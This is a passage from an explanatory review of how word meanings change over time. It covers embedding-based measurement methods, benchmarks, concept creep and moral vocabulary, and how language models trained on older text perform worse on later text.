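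Kinship terms follow the frequency rule more closely than the basic list does, but they also respond to social change. *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms* (Rácz, Passmore and colleagues, 2019) covers ten kinds of relative in 47 Indo-European languages. Some of the variation that frequency did not explain was related to how distant the relative was. Rácz and colleagues attribute this to social changes that shift the whole set of kinship terms together. A forecast that treats the terms as independent could therefore miss a sudden change in many of them.

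### The vocabulary outside the lists

Swadesh chose meanings that did not depend on culture, so his lists represent the words that a language keeps most easily. Guy notes that 200 words are less than 1 percent of a language's active vocabulary. The 1952 list contains "good", "bad" and "right", but Swadesh specified that "bad" meant harmful or unsuitable and "right" meant correct. The list has no entry for "fair", "cruel", "consent", "duty", "law" or "machine".

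Lees also checked a wider vocabulary of 1,010 English words from a dictionary of Indo-European synonyms, including many from religion, government and military life. Only 57 percent had cognates with the same meaning in Old English. If that loss had been steady, English would have kept 84 percent of these words every 300 years, compared with 94 percent of the basic list, but it was probably not steady. After the Norman Conquest of 1066, French speakers ran the government, the church and the army in England, and English took many of its words for those subjects from French. Political events can strongly affect such vocabulary, so it would be a mistake to treat 84 percent as a normal rate for the next three centuries.

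Even for basic words, the share kept differs from the share a frozen model would understand. Cognates count as kept but can look very different, and a model that had only read "caseum" might not recognize "queso". A word that drops off the list may also remain in the language with a related meaning. *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* points out that "hound" survives for certain breeds and for hunting dogs. A model frozen in Old English times could recognize the word but wrongly take it to mean any dog.

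The lists also leave out new senses of words that keep their old one. "Cloud" is on Swadesh's list, and English speakers still use it for the thing in the sky, so it counts as stable over the past fifty years. A model with a training cutoff in 1976 would misinterpret a request to save a file to the cloud, even though the word was in its training data.

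## How is change of meaning measured, and which words change most?

Swadesh's lists don't capture new senses of existing words, such as "cloud". To find these, researchers have to compare how people used a word in two periods. Linguists long did this by studying one word at a time in old texts. Computers can now use word embeddings to do it for thousands of words at once.

### Turning two sets of texts into a distance

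Researchers usually split dated texts into periods, build word embeddings from each period separately, align the sets of embeddings, and measure how far each word has moved between them.

Alignment is necessary because of how researchers build embeddings. In the simplest kind, each score corresponds to one neighbouring word, so scores from 1900 and 1990 can be compared directly. But the lists of scores are very long, and a few chance occurrences of a rare neighbour can distort them. Researchers therefore usually compress each list to a few hundred numbers, or use a program such as word2vec, which learns short lists by predicting which words occur near each other. These shorter lists have no fixed orientation, like a map without a compass, so one run of the program may put the farming words in the north and the next may put them in the east.

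In this invented example, each word has only two numbers, and the program has turned the whole 1990s map by a quarter circle:

| Word | 1900s | 1990s, before alignment | 1990s, after alignment | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| news | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| broadcast | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.4 |

Turning the later map back by a quarter circle returns "seed" and "news" to their old positions. "Broadcast" does not return to its old position. It used to lie in nearly the same direction as "seed", and now lies closer to "news". The last column gives the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two positions a and b as seen from the centre of the map:

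cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

For "broadcast", a · b is (3 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 6, and both lengths are √10, so the distance is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. Without the alignment, the distance would be 1.8, and even "seed" would appear to have moved by 1.0.

With real texts, nobody knows in advance which words have kept their meanings. The standard technique, orthogonal Procrustes, finds the single rotation that brings the words as a whole as close as possible to their old positions. It assumes that most words have barely changed, so that they determine the rotation and the changed words stand out. The alignment also removes any rotation that all words share.

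### Two centuries of books and two proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues applied this method decade by decade to six collections of text. Three were in English, and the others were in French, German and Chinese. The largest contained about 850 billion words from Google Books. The Chinese texts covered only 1950 to 1999, while the rest covered about two centuries.

The researchers first tested whether the method could detect 28 shifts already known to linguists, such as the movement of "gay" away from "happy" and towards "homosexual". On the largest English collection, word2vec got the direction right every time. They then looked at the ten words that had moved furthest in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of word2vec's ten were genuine changes. "Wanting", for example, once mainly meant "lacking" and came to express desire. Other words, such as "romance", had moved only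 because some of the scanned books contained advertisements.

Hamilton and colleagues then asked which words move fastest, and proposed two laws. The law of conformity holds that people change the meanings of frequent words more slowly. The law of innovation holds that words with many senses change faster than equally frequent words with few. As a formula, with f for a word's frequency and d for its number of senses:

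rate of change ∝ f^β₁ × d^β₂

Across the collections, β₁ was between −1.24 and −0.30, and β₂ was between 0.08 and 0.53. The researchers standardized the change scores before fitting the formula, so these exponents can't be read directly as an amount of change per decade.

d measures a word's number of senses indirectly, because dictionaries disagree about how many senses a word has. It depends on whether the words that occur near a word also occur near each other. "Mail" and "letter" both occur near "postage" and near each other, which suggests that "postage" has one sense. The neighbours of "still" are much more varied. Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that d exaggerates the number of senses of grammatical words such as "also".

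### What remains when the decades are shuffled

A law about language change should not hold in texts where the language has not changed. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) used this principle in *Outta Control* to test both laws. They shuffled five-word snippets of English fiction from 1900 to 1999 to make artificial decades, each containing equal amounts of text from all ten real decades. No word could have changed its meaning between the artificial decades, but the method still measured a change in every word. Rare words again seemed to change most. The correlation between frequency and change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

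The cause is sampling. In *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) note that a word with two equally common senses has a 50 percent chance of appearing to change its sense if it occurs only once in each period. If it occurs a thousand times in each, both senses will almost certainly appear in both periods. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved more generally that the expected cosine distance between two random samples of the same word's uses is above zero whenever there is any sampling variation. For embeddings based on simple counts, this distance shrinks as the word becomes more frequent.

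They also calculated how much of the variation in change scores the two laws could explain:

| Embeddings | Explained by | Real decades | Shuffled decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Frequency | 67% | 56% |
| Compressed | Frequency and number of senses | 68% | 60% |
| Uncompressed | Frequency | 8% | 0% |
| Uncompressed | Frequency and number of senses | 9% | 4% |

Most of the apparent effect therefore came from the method. The remaining effect suggests that frequency slightly influences change of meaning. The number of senses added only one percentage point in the real decades, too little to show a separate effect.

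Hamilton and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by starting each decade's word2vec run from the previous decade's embeddings, which limits random movement. Dubossarsky and colleagues mainly used a different kind of compressed embedding, but they report similar results with word2vec for random samples from a single year. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey, concluded that whether such laws exist was still an open question. In *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026), Zichert and Simons still cite the exchange as a reason to use careful controls. So although frequent use goes with long half-lives for basic words, it is little guarantee that a word will keep its senses.

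### Comparing single uses

Giving each word a single position also hides the differences between its senses. When "cell" gained its telephone sense, its position shifted, but the shift alone does not show whether a new sense appeared or an old one became more common. Modern language models represent each occurrence of a word separately, so researchers can use them to compare individual uses.

The most common way to turn these comparisons into one score is average pairwise distance, the mean distance between every earlier use and every later one. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) propose an alternative, average minimum distance. It measures the distance from each use to the closest use in the other period, then averages these distances, first from earlier uses to later ones and then from later uses to earlier ones.

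Suppose two uses of "cell" are 0.1 apart if they have the same sense and 0.9 apart if they do not. The earlier texts contain one use about a prison and one about biology. If the later texts also contain one of each, the meaning has not changed, but the average pairwise distance is (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.5 because the word has two senses. The average minimum distance, which compares each use only with the closest use from the other period, is 0.1.

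Adding a later use about a telephone raises the average pairwise distance only from 0.5 to 0.63, but more than doubles the average minimum distance, to 0.23. Each earlier use still has a match 0.1 away, while the later uses are on average (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.37 from their closest earlier match, which shows that the word has gained a sense and not lost one. For a frozen model, the distance from later to earlier uses matters most, because the model had no opportunity to learn a later use that has no close earlier match. In *Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Kishino, Yamagiwa and colleagues use a different matching method to measure change at each individual use.

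### A shared test with human judgments

By 2020, researchers had many such methods but hardly any common way to check them. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, organized a competition on texts in four languages:

| Language | Earlier texts | Later texts | Words tested | Words that gained or lost a sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1810–1860 | 1960–2010 | 37 | 43% |
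| German | 1800–1899 | 1946–1990 | 48 | 35% |
| Swedish | 1790–1830 | 1895–1903 | 31 | 26% |
| Latin | 2nd and 1st centuries BC | 1st to 21st centuries AD | 40 | 65% |

For the three modern languages, native speakers read pairs of sentences containing the same word and rated how closely its meanings were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). They rated up to 100 uses of each word from each period. A program then grouped the uses, keeping highly rated pairs together and low-rated pairs apart, and each group counted as a sense. For Latin, which has no native speakers, experts compared each use with dictionary definitions. The project took about 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours.

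The first subtask was to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense. In the modern languages, a sense counted as new if it occurred at most twice in the earlier sample and at least five times in the later one. The second subtask was to rank the words by their degree of change, which also reflects shifts in how common each sense is. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of sense i in the two periods, and mᵢ is the average of the two:

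degree of change = √(½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ))

The result is 0 if each sense has the same share in both periods and 1 if the periods have no sense in common. The organizers illustrate the subtasks with counts for "cell". The earlier period has 12 uses for a room, 18 in biology and none for a telephone, and the later one has 4, 11 and 18. The formula gives about 0.60 for these counts.

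A word can have a high degree of change without gaining a new sense. The German "Eintagsfliege", which scores 0.66, means "mayfly", and people also use it for anything short-lived. Its two main senses occurred in both periods, but one rose from 12 of 58 uses to 85 of 93, while the other fell from 45 to 6. A model trained on text from the earlier period and never retrained would have learned both senses but might choose the wrong one in later text.

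Thirty-three teams took part. The most accurate entry in the first subtask, described in *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020), built embeddings for each period, aligned them and measured the cosine between each word's embeddings. It was right for 68.7 percent of words on average, compared with 57.6 percent for always answering "no change". In the second subtask, the best ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Surprisingly, methods with one embedding per word in each period mostly beat those with a separate embedding for each use.

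In the human ratings, words with more senses had changed more, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.75 in the modern languages. This fits the law of innovation but is not a proper test of it, because the degree of change and the number of senses come from the same groups of uses, and a word with one unchanged sense scores 0 by definition. The ratings cannot properly test the law of conformity either, because the organizers matched changed and stable words for frequency.

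*Evaluating the Evaluator* raises several objections to the competition. Change is often gradual, and many uses fall between two senses, so the number of senses depends partly on how the program groups them. The human labels can also miss a change. The German noun "Seminar" was labelled stable, although the critics found strong evidence that it had shifted from meaning a university department to meaning a course. Some of the texts contain many scanning errors, with 212 misread words in a sample of 100 lines of early Swedish. One of the English test words was the noun "land", but the software often labelled the verb as the noun.

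The small number of words also makes the results uncertain. With 37 English words, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with true values from 0.21 to 0.71. Many differences between the teams may therefore be due to chance, so the scores are enough to tell a very good method from a poor one but not to rank similar methods reliably.

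### Where the methods stand now

The best methods have improved well beyond that margin. XL-LEXEME, a model from 2023, was trained on pairs of sentences labelled by whether a word had the same meaning in both. Its rankings of the competition's words correlated with the human rankings at 0.76 for English, 0.88 for German and 0.75 for Swedish, but −0.06 for Latin. Goworek and Dubossarsky tested it on seven languages, including Chinese and Norwegian. The average correlation was 0.64 with average pairwise distance and 0.69 with a version of their own measure that matches uses one to one.

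A distance measure can also be trained on labelled sentences. In *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Aida and Bollegala (2024) trained one to give more weight to the parts of an embedding that help distinguish senses. On English sentence pairs, this raised the accuracy of judging whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences from 78 to 90 percent.

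High scores do not show what has changed, so some linguists prefer methods they can inspect. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) count which words stand in each grammatical relation to a target word. In the nineteenth century, the adjectives that modified "plane" included "horizontal" and "vertical". In later texts, "military" and "American" became more common, which reflects the new sense "aircraft". The method's average correlation with the human rankings was only 0.24. In *ReFRAME or Remain* (2026), the same researchers count the kinds of situation in which a word occurs, such as selling or departing. The correlation for this method was 0.31 in English, the only language they tested.

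Researchers can also ask a chatbot-style model which sense a word has. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *The BD-LSC Dataset*, tested this on words with both slang and standard senses. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best overall when its prompt included a few worked examples. But all the systems scored only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare senses as much weight as common ones. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is weak evidence of what current ones could do.

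### Searching a whole vocabulary

In the competition, researchers had already chosen the words. Finding unknown changes across a whole vocabulary is much harder, because most words are stable and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Umarova and colleagues tested a range of recent methods on posts from a Liverpool Football Club fan forum, comparing 2011–2013 with 2017. People then checked each method's 15 highest-ranked words, excluding names. For most methods, fewer than half of these words had changed meaning.

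They left out names because the contexts in which a name appears change with events. The footballer Fernando Torres left Liverpool for another club in 2011, so fans wrote about him differently, but "Torres" still referred to the same man. The contexts of ordinary words can also change with the topics of discussion while their meanings stay the same.

Herman and Rychlý (2026), in *Detecting Subtle Sense Shift with Polysemy-Aware Trends*, searched web pages from May 2023 to May 2025 for changes that dictionary editors might want to record. They trained a small program on the new text because a large language model's knowledge of the language stops at its training cutoff. They examined the 30,000 most frequent words in English and in Czech, and a linguist checked the candidates with the steepest trends. About 26 percent of the English candidates and 51 percent of the Czech ones were of interest.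 One of the interesting candidates was "rag", which had gained a sense from the abbreviation for retrieval-augmented generation, a way of supplying language models with documents. A typical false alarm was "fertilizer", which had become more common in stock market news without changing its meaning.

### Why there is no agreed rate per century

These studies show that ordinary words change their senses within one or two centuries, but they don't show what share of the vocabulary does. The competition's organizers searched historical dictionaries for words that had changed and then added stable ones for comparison, so the 43 percent figure for English does not estimate that share. Umarova and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically checked a large enough sample of words from an unselected collection of texts.

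Automatic scores cannot fill this gap, because every word shows some movement and researchers have to choose how much counts as change. In the competition, Pražák and colleagues used the average score as their cut-off, one that would label a large share of words as changed in any pair of texts. *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language, bases its cut-off on the mean and spread of the scores for each pair of centuries. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off 0.8 standard deviations from the mean always selects about 21 percent of words, however much the language has changed.

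Lexical replacement is easier to count than change of meaning, because Swadesh's lists specify which meanings to check. Changes of meaning have no such standard list, and people often disagree about whether a use shows a new sense or just an old sense in a new context.

Herman and Rychlý looked at 500 words for which their program had found no significant trend, and found no missed changes. This is statistically compatible with anything from none to about 0.6 percent of such words having changed in two years. If the same risk applied to every word for a century, between almost none and 26 percent of words would change. Even this wide range assumes that two years are long enough to notice a slow change.

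The share of changed words would also not measure how often a frozen model misinterprets a sentence, because people may rarely use a new sense. The Swedish word "ledning" gained a sense during the nineteenth century, but only 14 of the 72 later uses in the competition had that sense. A model with only the older senses could still have interpreted about four-fifths of those uses correctly.

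## Do words for values and norms change in their own way?

There is no agreed rate of semantic change for ordinary words, so it is hard to tell whether words for values and norms change faster. Another difficulty is that calling something "cruel", "fair" or "harassment" both describes and judges it, so people's use of these words can shift when their morals change as well as when the language does.

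### Three changes that look alike

The meaning of a value word can change. In the seventeenth century, "to harass" could mean to tire someone out or to raid a territory repeatedly. A reader who knew only those senses would misunderstand a complaint about harassment at work.

A word can also come to cover new cases while its sense stays much the same. "Harassment" now means roughly "repeated unwanted behaviour that distresses someone". According to *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English* (Vylomova and Haslam, 2021), psychologists at first used the word mainly for sexual approaches, and later also for other kinds of unwanted attention.

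People's moral opinions can also change while a word keeps the same sense and applies to the same cases. Suppose office workers in 1975 and in 2025 all agree that a manager's daily sexual remarks to a secretary are harassment, but many in 1975 think the secretary should put up with it, while most in 2025 think the company should dismiss the manager.

A researcher who could talk to people at both dates would describe the manager's remarks and ask what "harassment" means, whether the remarks count as harassment, and how wrong the remarks are. Old texts rarely contain direct answers to such questions. Corpus methods mostly use the words that occur near "harassment", and any of the three changes can alter those. In general American texts of the 1990s, Vylomova and Haslam found that the words used most like "harassment" included "complaint", "lawsuit" and "misconduct". Writers may have been applying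 the word to new kinds of behaviour, or people may have begun to sue over behaviour they already called harassment. The distinction matters for a frozen model because a new dictionary could correct an outdated sense but would provide little information about a change in moral opinion.

### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam, in *Concept Creep* (2016), argued that the meanings of psychology's words for harm had widened in recent decades. His examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. Horizontal creep extends a concept to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder ones.

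*Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (2021) traces both horizontal and vertical expansion in the meaning of "bullying". In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. They later extended it horizontally, to adults at work, shunning and online messages, and vertically, to acts that were unintentional, happened only once, or targeted someone of equal or higher standing. Applying the word to online messages only adds new cases, but dropping the requirement of repetition changes the definition, so it is not always clear whether a word has gained a new sense or only covers new cases.

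Haslam suggested that people had become more sensitive to harm, and that as severe violence became rarer they began to apply the same words to milder cases. Some of the results are welcome. Calling neglectful parenting "abuse", for example, marks it as a problem that needs a remedy. But widening a word's meaning may also make severe harms seem trivial, or leave the original concept without a name. *Language change harms our ability to communicate and understand, researcher argues* (2024) reports that an ethicist at the University of Leeds raised the second worry about words such as "gaslighting" and "woke".

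### Testing concept creep in large collections of text

Vylomova and Haslam studied the words "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" in more than 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles and about 250,000 general American texts, both from 1970 to 2017. To measure a word's breadth, they drew up to 50 sentences containing it from each decade, averaged the embeddings of the surrounding words in each sentence, and compared the averages for every pair of sentences. They treated a word as broader when its sentences were less alike.

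"Addiction" fitted the prediction well in psychology. In the 1980s the words closest to it included "heroin" and "narcotic", and by the 2010s they also included "internet" and "gaming". In the general texts, its closest words were still about drugs. "Harassment" and "bullying" also broadened overall after 1990, although "bullying" narrowed again in psychology in the 2010s.

The other two words did not fit. "Trauma" hardly broadened, even though it moved from physical injury towards psychological stress. "Prejudice" narrowed in psychology in the 2010s but kept broadening in the general texts. Vylomova and Haslam add that their measure mainly detects horizontal creep and can easily miss vertical creep.

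Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, therefore measured sentiment and intensity as well as breadth. They studied "mental health" and "mental illness" in similar collections from 1970 to 2016, with "perception" as a neutral word for comparison. To measure sentiment, they used a survey in which people rated almost 14,000 words from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant). For each year, they averaged the ratings of the words that occurred within five words of the term. They measured intensity the same way, using ratings of how emotionally arousing each word is.

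| Measure and texts | "Mental health" | "Mental illness" | "Perception" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, psychology | Broader | Broader | Broader |
| Breadth, general texts | Narrower | No trend reported | Broader |
| Sentiment, psychology | More negative | More negative | No trend reported |
| Sentiment, general texts since 1990 | More negative | More positive | More negative |
| Arousal, psychology | Higher | Higher | Higher |

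The arousal score rose in psychology, although vertical creep should lower it because people describe milder cases in calmer language. Baes and colleagues also counted how often writers put adjectives such as "severe" or "serious" before "mental illness". This became more common in psychology, then less common. They suggest that writers may have added "serious" because "mental illness" alone had come to include milder conditions.

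The results for "perception" are a bigger problem for the theory, because the word does not refer to harm, yet it broadened in both collections. The texts may have become more varied, which would make almost any word look broader. The year of publication usually explained more of the variation for the two mental health terms than for "perception", so some of their change may be specific to them, but it is unclear how much.

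Other researchers combine arousal and negative sentiment into a single score for severity. One study found that the severity of "trauma" had fallen in psychology abstracts since the 1970s, as the theory predicts. Critics also say that psychiatrists now diagnose ordinary sadness and worry as illness. *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* therefore tested the words "anxiety" and "depression". The researchers expected the severity of both to fall, but it rose.

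In *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025) studied the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "depression" rose, while "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant trend. The rise was no longer significant once they accounted for how closely each text's words were related to mental health. The likely reason is that "depression" can also mean an economic slump, and the word had become more common in texts about mental health, where the language around it is more negative. The balance between its senses had shifted, but there was no clear sign that the psychological sense had itself become more severe.

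Psychiatry offers a rare way to test whether definitions have loosened while the cases stay the same. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a pooled analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the main American manual of mental disorders, published from 1980 to 2013. Looser criteria would have produced more diagnoses under the later editions. The analysis found no general loosening, although the criteria for autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and some eating disorders had become more inclusive.

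### The moral sentiment of words since 1800

Concept creep concerns a few decades and one group of words. To follow moral attitudes over two centuries, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used the word embeddings that Hamilton and colleagues had built from Google Books. They took lists of words for virtues and vices from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled, and calculated the average position of each list. They then estimated the moral sentiment of any other word from its distance to the two averages:

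probability of "virtue" = e^(−distance to virtues) ÷ (e^(−distance to virtues) + e^(−distance to vices))

A word at a distance of 1.0 from the virtues and 1.5 from the vices would have a probability of 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 0.22) = 0.62 of belonging with the virtues. When Xie and colleagues removed each listed word in turn and had the method classify it, it classified 90 percent of them correctly in the 1990s texts. The scores correlated only moderately (0.43) with people's ratings of how pleasant words are, though a word such as "dessert" can be pleasant without being moral.

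Two of the three words that Xie and colleagues chose as illustrations changed in different ways. "Slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice and moved steadily towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. Its definition hardly changed, so this is mostly a change of moral opinion. "Gay" became morally charged because it gained a new sense, "homosexual", in the twentieth century. The method gives both words the same kind of curve, so a reader could not tell from the curves alone which kind of change had occurred.

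"Democracy", the third word, moved from negative to positive, and its history combines all three kinds of change. In 1787 James Madison, a main drafter of the United States Constitution, used "pure democracy" for a small society whose citizens assemble and govern in person. He considered such societies turbulent and preferred a republic with elected representatives, which most people now call a democracy. The standard for applying the word has also risen. In 1900 people called the United States a democracy although most American women could not vote, and few would now use the word for a country that denied women the vote. The German historian Reinhart Koselleck, a founder of the history of concepts, argued that much of German political vocabulary changed in this way between about 1750 and 1850. If he was right, political words may change in bursts, and an average rate per century would poorly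 predict the change in any particular century.

Xie and colleagues also searched the 10,000 most frequent nouns for the fastest changes. "Propaganda" moved towards vice faster than any other word, which fits its history. But "cheerfulness" and "candour" were also among the ten fastest in that direction, and it is hard to believe that English speakers came to disapprove of either. The method seems more reliable for broad patterns than for single words.

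Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of moral semantics through metaphorization*, looked for a pattern in how words acquire moral meanings. In the 1820s, for example, "discrimination" was used in similar contexts to "distinguishing" and "traits", but by the 1900s the words used most like it included "unfair" and "prejudice". The researchers identified 375 words from a modern dictionary of moral terms, and 429 from a historical thesaurus, whose meanings had become markedly more moral since 1800. They estimated how concrete each word was from the 100 words used in the most similar contexts. On average, the words became more abstract around the time they gained their moral meaning, more so than at randomly chosen dates. By contrast, earlier studies had found that English words in general tend to become more concrete.

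Words for vices also gained more unpleasant neighbours as they became moral, while words for virtues did not gain more pleasant ones. This is fairly good evidence that moral words change in a characteristic direction, but not that they change faster, because Ramezani and colleagues selected words that had changed a lot.

### Euphemisms and slurs

The word "slavery" stayed in use while people's attitude toward slavery changed. The opposite happens in what linguists call the euphemism treadmill. A polite substitute for an embarrassing or stigmatized word picks up the old associations because people's attitude hasn't changed, so they replace the substitute too. English speakers have gone through "privy", "latrine", "water closet" and "toilet", and many Americans now say "restroom".

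The same happens with words for people. In the early twentieth century, American doctors used "moron" and "imbecile" as clinical terms. After these became insults, "mental retardation" took their place. That became an insult too, and in 2010 the United States Congress replaced it with "intellectual disability" in many federal laws. As long as the stigma lasts, the current term is likely to become an insult as well.

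Some groups reclaim insults that others use against them, as activists began to do with "queer" around 1990. Many people now use the word as a neutral or positive description, but others still hear it as an insult, and some of the people it describes dislike it. A sentence containing the word can therefore be friendly or hostile depending on who is speaking.

Neutral words can also become insults while keeping their ordinary sense. "Snowflake" still means a flake of snow, but people also use it for someone they consider oversensitive. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, published a lexicon of such words. They started with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists of offensive language and narrowed them down in stages:

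1. They removed very short words, plurals and words without a suitable entry in Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. This left 6,696.
2. They kept 2,503 words that had both a neutral and a derogatory sense and that occurred in both old and modern texts. The old texts were American newspapers from 1770 to 1964, and the modern ones were about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024.
3. A small language model read each word's definitions without seeing the word itself, and judged whether they included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning. It kept 522.
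4. Two larger models, both from Google's Gemini 3 family, judged these words twice, once in the role of a linguist of the early twentieth century and once in the role of a modern one. Each model did this ten times. Both models found 23 words that were offensive in one period but not in the other.
5. The researchers checked examples of actual use and removed four more words, including "troll" and "yahoo".

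The remaining 19 words have 117 senses, 73 of them neutral and 44 derogatory. Some of the words began as terms for objects ("snowflake", "ratchet"), others as names ("karen") or technical descriptions ("inbred").

The selection was unstable. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20 percent of the words they picked, and runs of different models only about 5 percent. All 19 words also went from neutral to derogatory, which Franzese and colleagues attribute to the texts they used. Newspapers rarely printed insults, whereas most of the modern posts come from extremist forums. "Swine" is on the list, although people were calling each other swine long before 1770. The lexicon could help test whether a system can tell an insult from an ordinary use, but we can't use it to estimate how often neutral words become slurs, or whether this is more common than the reverse.

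### Do value words change faster?

At present, the evidence that moral words change in a typical direction is stronger than the evidence that they change faster than other words. The histories of "democracy", "bullying" and "discrimination" make faster change plausible, but researchers picked many of these words because they had changed or seemed likely to have changed, and one could make a similar list of technical words, such as "mouse", "cell" and "cloud". Baes and colleagues' control word also broadened, and two of Vylomova and Haslam's five words did not fit the predictions.

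The closest model for a fair test is a study of emotion words. Xu, Stellar and Xu (2021), in *Evolution of emotion semantics*, compared the meanings of 123 English and 112 French words in the 1890s and the 1990s. They avoided cosine distance, which tends to exaggerate the effect of a word's frequency. For each word they listed the 100 nearest neighbours in each period and calculated:

rate of change = 1 − (neighbours in both lists ÷ neighbours in either list)

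If 60 neighbours appear in both lists, there are 140 different neighbours, and the rate is 1 − 60/140 = 0.57. Xu and colleagues then estimated the separate effects of how common a word was, how typical an emotion it named, and how pleasant that emotion was. In both languages, common words changed less than rare ones, and words for typical emotions, such as "fear" and "joy", changed less than words for less typical ones, such as "zest" and "hysteria". Pleasantness made no significant difference. An emotional charge, good or bad, therefore doesn't necessarily make a word unstable, though this may not hold for words that pass moral judgment.

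A similar study of value words would compare each one with a non-moral word of the same part of speech that was equally common at the start and had a similar number of senses. The two words should also be equally abstract, because Xie and colleagues found that abstract nouns tend to gain moral meaning faster than concrete ones. Comparing "cruelty" with "table" would mix up the effects of morality and abstractness. The researchers would need to measure both groups in texts with a stable mix of topics, and again in shuffled texts, where any apparent change must come from the method.

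The choice of value words matters just as much. A modern list of moral terms includes words such as "discrimination" that gained a moral meaning only recently, and leaves out words that have lost theirs. The fairest list would contain the words that had a moral meaning at the start of the period, whether or not they kept it.

Even this test would not separate a change in what a word covers from a change in moral opinion. Separating them requires judgments of the same cases at different dates, as in the studies of psychiatric diagnosis. Court records might provide some for earlier centuries, since they often describe what a person did and how the court judged it. For future changes, researchers could show the same short descriptions of acts to a new group of people every ten years and ask both whether each act is cruel and how wrong it is.

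## How much worse do models get on later text, and why?

A language can change without making a frozen model much less useful, for example if words gain new senses that people rarely use. To measure the effect, researchers train a model on text up to a certain date and test it on later text. So far they have done this over gaps of a few decades at most, and mostly with models far smaller than today's.

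### Early results

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues trained pairs of models with 287 million weights each. In each pair, one model learned only from text up to September 2017, and the other learned from the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. The researchers then tested how well both models predicted the same unseen articles from 2018 and 2019. The second model served as a control, because some months' articles are harder to predict than others.

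| Text | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, outdated model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.1 | 22.5 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 16% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 21.4 | 23.1 | 8% |

The gap grew over the two years. The 16 percent figure also partly reflects how much text from the test years the up-to-date model was trained on. Such text made up about 35 percent of its training data in the larger news collection and only 6 percent in the smaller one.

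Predictions worsened fastest for numbers and names, such as those of politicians who had recently come to power. They worsened more slowly for common nouns, but there are so many common nouns that they accounted for most of the overall trend. The outdated model was also poor at predicting terms for new social movements, such as "MeToo". For 287 words that were new or had suddenly become common, its perplexity was about 110, roughly five times its average.

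A larger outdated model fell behind an up-to-date model at the same rate as a smaller one did. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model with 448 million weights, and it predicted better than the smaller outdated model. But by late 2019, the small up-to-date model predicted better than the large outdated one.

Worse prediction did not always mean worse performance on a task. When the researchers asked who held a certain government office in 2019, accuracy was steadily lower the earlier a model's training text ended. But when they asked questions about a 2009 news article and supplied the article, a model trained on text up to 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on text up to 2009. The answers were in the article, so the model only had to find and copy them.

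Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared eight tasks. They took GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on labelled examples of a task. All the examples came from one period, and the researchers then tested the model on other periods. They summarized the results in a degradation score. If S(s, t) is the score on period t of a model fine-tuned on period s, then:

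D(s, t) = (S(t, t) − S(s, t)) × sign(s − t)

The bracketed term is the points lost by using examples from the wrong period. The sign is −1 if the examples are too old and +1 if too new, so losses in the two directions lie along one rising line instead of forming a V. The slope of the line gives the points lost per time step, and the degradation score is the average slope over all test periods.

The largest losses came in judging whether a Republican or a Democrat had written a politician's tweet. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and take account of both missed cases and false alarms:

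| Fine-tuned on tweets from | Score on 2015 tweets | Score on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

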